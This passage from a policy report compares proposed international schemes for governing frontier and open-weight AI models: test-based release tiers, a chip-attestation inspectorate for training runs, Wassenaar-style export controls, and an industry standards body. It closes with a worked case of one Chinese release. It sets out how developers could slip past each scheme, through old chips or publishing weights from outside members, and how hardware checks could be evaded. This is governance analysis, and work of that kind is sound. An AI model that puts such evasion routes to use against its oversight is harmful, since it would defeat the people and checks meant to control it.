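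| UNIDIR's proliferation project | Launch, August 2025 | Article on open-source AI, November 2026 | 15 months |
| WAICO | Chinese proposal, July 2025 | Signed agreement, July 2026 | 12 months |

Open models usually trail closed ones at hacking by four to seven months, and even WAICO took longer than that to reach a signature. But the scientific panel already exists and could issue a brief on a new model within weeks. An annual dialogue cannot react that quickly, and 193 governments probably cannot agree on a text in that time.

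The record on consensus is more mixed. Governments with very poor relations did agree on the working group's final report and the text of the cybercrime convention, partly by omitting difficult questions or leaving them to national law. In the working group, the American and Israeli objections kept the discussion of AI threats short just as those threats were becoming serious. WAICO can vote when consensus fails, which should make it quicker, but it gained this flexibility by starting without most of the states that would have disagreed with China.

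The lack of power over developers matters most when a model is released. A handful of governments have authority over the companies that train leading models, and adding 180 more to the negotiations would make a restriction fairer but no easier to enforce. After release, however, attackers can rent a server in almost any country, stolen money can pass through several more, and each network owner has to install its own fixes. If a country stays out of an agreement on evidence or warnings, neither the United States nor China can fill the gap, so broad membership in these agreements is worth some delay.

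Warnings would be the easiest place to start. Allied agencies have no duty to share attack data with Togo or Paraguay before publishing it. UN members already keep a directory of contact points for cyber incidents, set up during the working group's talks. They could use it to send every government the technical traces of an attack framework on the day an agency confirmed them, without first agreeing on whether anyone should publish open weights.

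## Proposals for new international institutions

No UN body can examine a model before its developer publishes the weights. Researchers and company executives have proposed new institutions that could do this, or that would control the chips that models depend on. The proposals fall into four groups: release rules based on test results, an inspectorate for large training runs, shared export controls, and a standards body that can keep a developer out of a market. Most are modeled on existing institutions that regulate nuclear material, nerve agents, spyware or stockbrokers, so their prospects depend partly on how closely AI models resemble what those institutions regulate.

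### Release tiers based on tests

Each developer currently decides for itself whether a model is safe to publish. Özcan and colleagues, at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, give an example from 2025, when Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might help people build biological or chemical weapons. DeepSeek then published, with few restrictions, an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. R1 may still have been the less dangerous model, since general benchmarks do not measure knowledge of weapons, but there was no common test to determine this.

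Özcan and colleagues propose that national AI safety institutes agree on tests for specific threats and on the results at which a model becomes too dangerous to publish freely. A developer would make a "safety case", which sets out its claims about the model and the evidence for each. Most models would stay open. A more dangerous model with clear scientific value might go only to researchers with verified credentials, much as UK Biobank shares medical data. Other users could work with it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that does not give them the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any of these forms of access.

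The institutes would have no power to stop a release. Özcan and colleagues would prefer a formal global standard, such as an ISO certification, but think creating one would take too long, so they propose starting with thresholds and test methods from the institutes. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel expect the system to develop from voluntary industry efforts into binding law.

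*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a stricter system for the United States alone. Federal agencies would sort models into hazard levels, as the Department of Energy does with nuclear facilities, and publish the levels within six months. Independent examiners would work inside AI companies to check their safeguards. Other countries could adopt the same levels, but the examiners would have no right to enter laboratories abroad, including those in China.

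Institutes could check most of the tier system by testing models before release and the published weights afterwards. The tier for verified researchers is the hardest to police. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online. A sandbox avoids this problem because the weights stay with the developer.

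Özcan and colleagues also want outside specialists to help design the tests. Their model is the Scientific Advisory Board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which regularly assesses whether advances in chemistry affect the treaty banning these weapons. They illustrate the need for specialists with two reports on AI and biology. The US National Academies studied specialised design tools, while RAND studied general language models and found the danger more urgent. Both concluded that AI could not yet create a biological threat without expert help, but a government could easily base different policies on each report. For hacking, hospital and power grid operators could identify which simulated attacks resemble the ones they fear. Petropoulos and colleagues also suggest that the institutes exchange information with bodies such as NATO's cyber defence centre.

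The comparison with chemistry works well for expert advice. Chlorine purifies water but can also kill people, so the treaty prohibits using it for harm without banning it. However, the OPCW has a treaty with 193 member states and inspectors who visit chemical plants, while the safety institutes have neither. Treaty members can also be slow to change a rule. Attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018, but the treaty's list of controlled chemicals did not include these agents until June 2020. Safety institutes could change a voluntary threshold much faster.

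DeepSeek's release policy already uses tiers, so at least one major Chinese developer accepts them when it sets the rules itself. A shared system would improve on that policy if its tiers were based on what a model can do, regardless of what competitors have published. Gomes is the clearest opponent of limits on weights and would put controls in hardware instead.

### An inspectorate for large training runs

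The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from civilian uses to weapons. Its inspectors compare a country's records with what they measure at its facilities and use seals and cameras to monitor stored material. The agency can report a violation to the UN Security Council but cannot itself punish the country.

Gomes argues that AI will probably need an international body with a similar function, and proposes three initial rules for it to oversee:

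1. Chips record every training run above a set amount of computing power, with a digital signature that makes tampering detectable.
2. The most capable models run only on chips that can prove their identity, so that nobody can start unauthorised copies.
3. Chips confirm at regular intervals that they are complying. A chip that misses a check loses some of its abilities but does not shut down.

The rules rely on a design called FlexHEG, which puts an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that enforces them. The processor could confirm that training a model took fewer than a certain number of FLOP without revealing how the developer trained it. Several states could jointly control the rules. Gomes also wants regional bodies, for example under the African Union or ASEAN, to carry out the checks so that rich countries do not run the whole system.

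Inspectors could then account for computing time much as the IAEA accounts for uranium. Suppose a data centre has 20,000 chips, which gives it 14.4 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Its operator declares 7 million for training and 5 million for serving customers, leaving 2.4 million unexplained. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the unexplained hours are enough for about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. After three such months, the total would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The chips may have been idle, but inspectors would know to ask the operator about the unexplained hours.

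The nuclear comparison fits chips fairly well. Advanced chips are scarce, a handful of companies make them, and a large cluster is hard to hide. But chips have far more innocent uses than enriched uranium, so inspectors would have to check huge numbers of ordinary businesses or accept large gaps. Reaching a given ability also takes less training as methods improve, so a fixed training threshold would miss a growing number of dangerous models.

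The comparison with nuclear safeguards fails for model weights because copying them leaves the original untouched, so inspectors cannot discover a theft by checking what remains, as they can with plutonium. A single developer outside the system can also give a model's weights to anyone with an internet connection by publishing them, whereas North Korea's bomb did not give every other country a bomb.

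Gomes's second rule also conflicts with the aim of keeping weights open. If the most capable models could run only as authorised copies on approved chips, nobody could freely download and run them. Gomes says the rules would not restrict how models are deployed, but this one would. If the rule applied only to new chips, people could still run published weights on old ones.

Old chips are a problem for the whole scheme because they would keep working for years. Gomes compares this to the Montreal Protocol, which allowed several years to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Delay is riskier with AI, because one developer using old chips could train a dangerous model and publish it. Most existing hardware for secure computing also relies on ordinary processors, and AI chips were about 12 times faster on average in one set of tests that Gomes cites. Computers without an internet connection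 are easier to include, since their chips could carry licences that expire unless someone renews them in person.

Gomes considers adoption a bigger obstacle than technology. The Future of Life Institute recommended in 2025 that the United States require tamper-resistant modules and location checks on some AI chips. Chip companies might accept a single international standard to avoid many national ones, but have not promised to. China has reason to distrust modules in American chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20 chip, which Nvidia denied. An open design that Chinese engineers could inspect would help, but they would also have to trust that the factory had followed it.

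### Shared export controls and the Wassenaar precedent

The Wassenaar Arrangement coordinates export controls on conventional weapons and on technology with both civilian and military uses. It has 42 members, including the United States, Russia, India and most EU countries, but not China. The members agree on a common list by consensus, and each country writes the list into its own law and makes its own licensing decisions. They exchange information about some of these decisions, but the arrangement has no inspectors and cannot punish a member.

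An AI version could add the weights of models above a certain level of hacking ability to the list. Members would require companies to get a licence before sending such weights abroad, and would ideally refuse buyers that another member had refused. The arrangement's attempt to control hacking tools shows that such a rule can easily harm defenders.

In December 2013 the members added controls related to "intrusion software", after reports that European companies had sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents. The term covers programs that evade a computer's defences to take data or change how other programs run. The controls applied to products for creating, delivering or operating such programs, and to the technology for developing them, but not to the programs themselves.

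Security researchers objected strongly when the US government published its draft of the rule in May 2015. To prove that a flaw is real, a researcher often writes an exploit and explains how it works, and that explanation could count as controlled technology. A researcher in Texas might have needed a licence to report a flaw to a company in Germany, or to discuss it with a foreign colleague in the same office. Google warned that it might need thousands of licences. Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo that year, citing the legal complications. Meanwhile, the spyware company Hacking Team obtained a broad export licence from the Italian government, which revoked it in 2016.

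The US government dropped its draft and asked the other members to renegotiate. In December 2017 the members exempted technology that people share to disclose flaws or respond to cyber incidents. They also narrowed the control on operating tools to those that command and control intrusion software, and excluded ordinary software updates. The American rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original decision. It includes an exception that allows many cybersecurity exports without a licence.

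The Wassenaar amendments worked by separating defensive exchanges from offensive ones. Officials can exempt a flaw report because it has a sender, a recipient and a purpose, whereas model weights can be used for any purpose. A Wassenaar rule could allow a company to send unpublished weights to a hospital's security team and forbid it to send them to a spyware firm, but it could not separate defensive users from offensive ones when anyone can download the weights.

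The Wassenaar list also excludes software in the public domain, which it defines much as American export law defines published information. Members would have to change this exclusion or act before publication. Any member, including Russia, can block a change to the list. China is not a member, so the list would not apply to a Chinese company publishing from China. China would be more likely to accept a new arrangement that it helped to design, though it would probably want easier access to chips in return.

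Gomes suggests encouraging compliance by giving companies easier access to foreign markets if they build tamper-resistant modules into their chips. The modules would reveal whether buyers followed the rules. The United States already attaches conditions to some exports. Since 2007 it has let approved organisations abroad receive certain goods without individual licences if they accept monitoring. In August 2025 it allowed Nvidia and AMD to sell some chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. The first arrangement is a better model, because the government can't learn how buyers use the chips by taking a share of the revenue.

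### A standards body that controls market access

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a body for AI similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). American stockbrokers that deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, which writes rules for its members, examines their conduct, and can fine or expel them. The federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it.

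Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, wants the body to choose a set of benchmarks and update them regularly. A model that passed certain thresholds would count as "frontier-class", and its developer as a frontier lab. At first, labs would voluntarily submit these models for up to 30 days of review before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, every frontier-class model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs if the danger became serious enough.

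Hassabis says the rules could cover open and foreign models, while weaker models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test models for hacking ability, biological threats and attempts to bypass safeguards. It would initially consult AI labs about the tests, but later write its own and keep them secret so that developers could not train for them. Industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers.

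Peers' *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support* lists OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella among the idea's supporters. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had suggested about a month earlier that the government supervise AI much as the Federal Aviation Administration supervises aviation. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Hassabis, Altman and Amodei all want outside testing and a US-led body that can limit access to systems it considers too dangerous.

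The White House considered a version of the plan that would have put the new body under the SEC (Fortune, 2026). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it publicly, and the effort stalled. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry first, according to 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. In September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to set up a body by the end of 2026 or early 2027 that would have no government oversight. They tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

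The Authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, define how companies should carry out their earlier promises, and certify auditors. Its founders have not decided whether it would test models itself. CAISI already does some of this work, but some of the Authority's planners think CAISI may have too few resources. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody has set out the Authority's enforcement powers. Unless a law requires companies to join or to pass a test, it would lack FINRA's main strength.

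Open-weight developers have particular reason to worry about who writes the rules. 李 reports that the first round of assessments would probably leave out Meta and many open-source developers, though the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. They might then have to follow rules that closed competitors had written. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the head of the Canadian company Cohere has accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The government's framework for reviewing models drew a similar complaint. Open-source developers were mostly absent from the preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Hassabis's proposal to give them seats on the board would help if they had enough votes to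 affect the thresholds.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare industry funding to the credit-rating system before the 2008 financial crisis, in which companies paid the agencies that rated them. They would let industry pay for shared testing equipment but not for writing the standards. They would also put funding and model access in the same multi-year contracts, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either after a bad result. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, also wants independent standards and audits, and rejects a regulator under White House control.

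FINRA is a poor model for handling secrets. Nguyen and colleagues point out that its examinations have never produced information that was itself a national security asset. A body with early access to every leading model would know which software each could break into, and foreign spies would try hard to get that information. Developers would have to trust the body's security before they handed over unpublished weights, and a Chinese company would probably not trust an American body.

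The United States could invite other governments to help run the American standards body. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reserving seats for allies, who would otherwise be reluctant to accept an American body funded by industry. Enough governments may be interested, since 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of the most advanced AI on 22 September. China would be harder to persuade, and ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* questions why it would follow an American standards body.

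The comparison with brokers is weakest for open weights. A broker that FINRA expels loses its American customers. An open-weight developer that was similarly excluded would lose paying customers too, but Americans could still download its model. In *Import AI 465*, Anthropic co-founder Clark welcomes how specific Hassabis's plan is, but observes that most AI policy assumes a few companies control access to the models. He thinks open releases as strong as Kimi K3 completely change this.

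### One model under all four schemes

*Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot began selling access to the model on 23 October 2026. On 5 November, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (TechNode, 2026) reported that the weights were on Hugging Face. Suppose another Chinese company now plans to release an equally capable model on the same schedule. Suppose also that all four schemes exist, and that China belongs to the tier system and the inspectorate but not to the export regime or the standards body.

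| Scheme | Before training | Before release | A month after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release tiers | Nothing to test yet | Institutes test the model and advise limited access | Institutes can test again and warn defenders |
| Inspectorate | New chips are ready to record the run | Inspectors know the training compute but not the hacking ability | Only new chips can block unauthorised copies |
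| Export regime | Members can refuse to supply chips | Members have no authority over weights in China | Published weights are exempt |
| Standards body | No role, unless it has called a slowdown | It can test the model if the developer cooperates, and can refuse entry to the US market | It can stop American companies from hosting the model |

The inspectorate could easily miss the most important stage of training. K3.1 Pro, for example, is a further-trained version of Kimi K3. If the original training took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the further training took another 5 × 10²⁴, a rule that covered only single runs above 10²⁵ FLOP would not cover the further training. Inspectors would need to add up the compute from both runs and confirm which weights the developer had started from.

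The main problem before release is time, because only about 12 days would pass between launch and publication. That is long enough for a quick check like the one UK AISI and CAISI made of Kimi K3, but not for a fuller assessment. Hassabis's plan allows more time because the review happens before any release. A 30-day review of a model that goes on sale on 23 October would have to begin by 23 September.

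The testers would need the model's weights, not only the developer's description. Moonshot said it had cut hacking data before it released K3.1 Pro, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The model still did well enough in the British tests that a tier system with a threshold at Claude Mythos 5's level would have kept the weights from general release.

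A month after release, the standards body could still stop American cloud companies from offering the model, if the law gave it that power. Safety institutes could also tell network owners what the model can do. Neither measure would affect someone with a private copy in another country.

A developer could avoid each scheme in a different way. It could ignore the tiers and publish its weights, which would give other developers less reason to withhold similar models. It could avoid the inspectorate by using old chips, or Chinese ones made without the new modules, though a large training run might take longer. It could avoid the export regime by training in China with whatever chips it could get and publishing the weights from there.

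A company like Moonshot, which sells access to its models, might submit a model to the standards body for testing to keep its American customers, even if the Chinese government never joined. A developer that relied on state funding, or sold only within China, would lose much less by staying outside the body, and it could publish the same weights.
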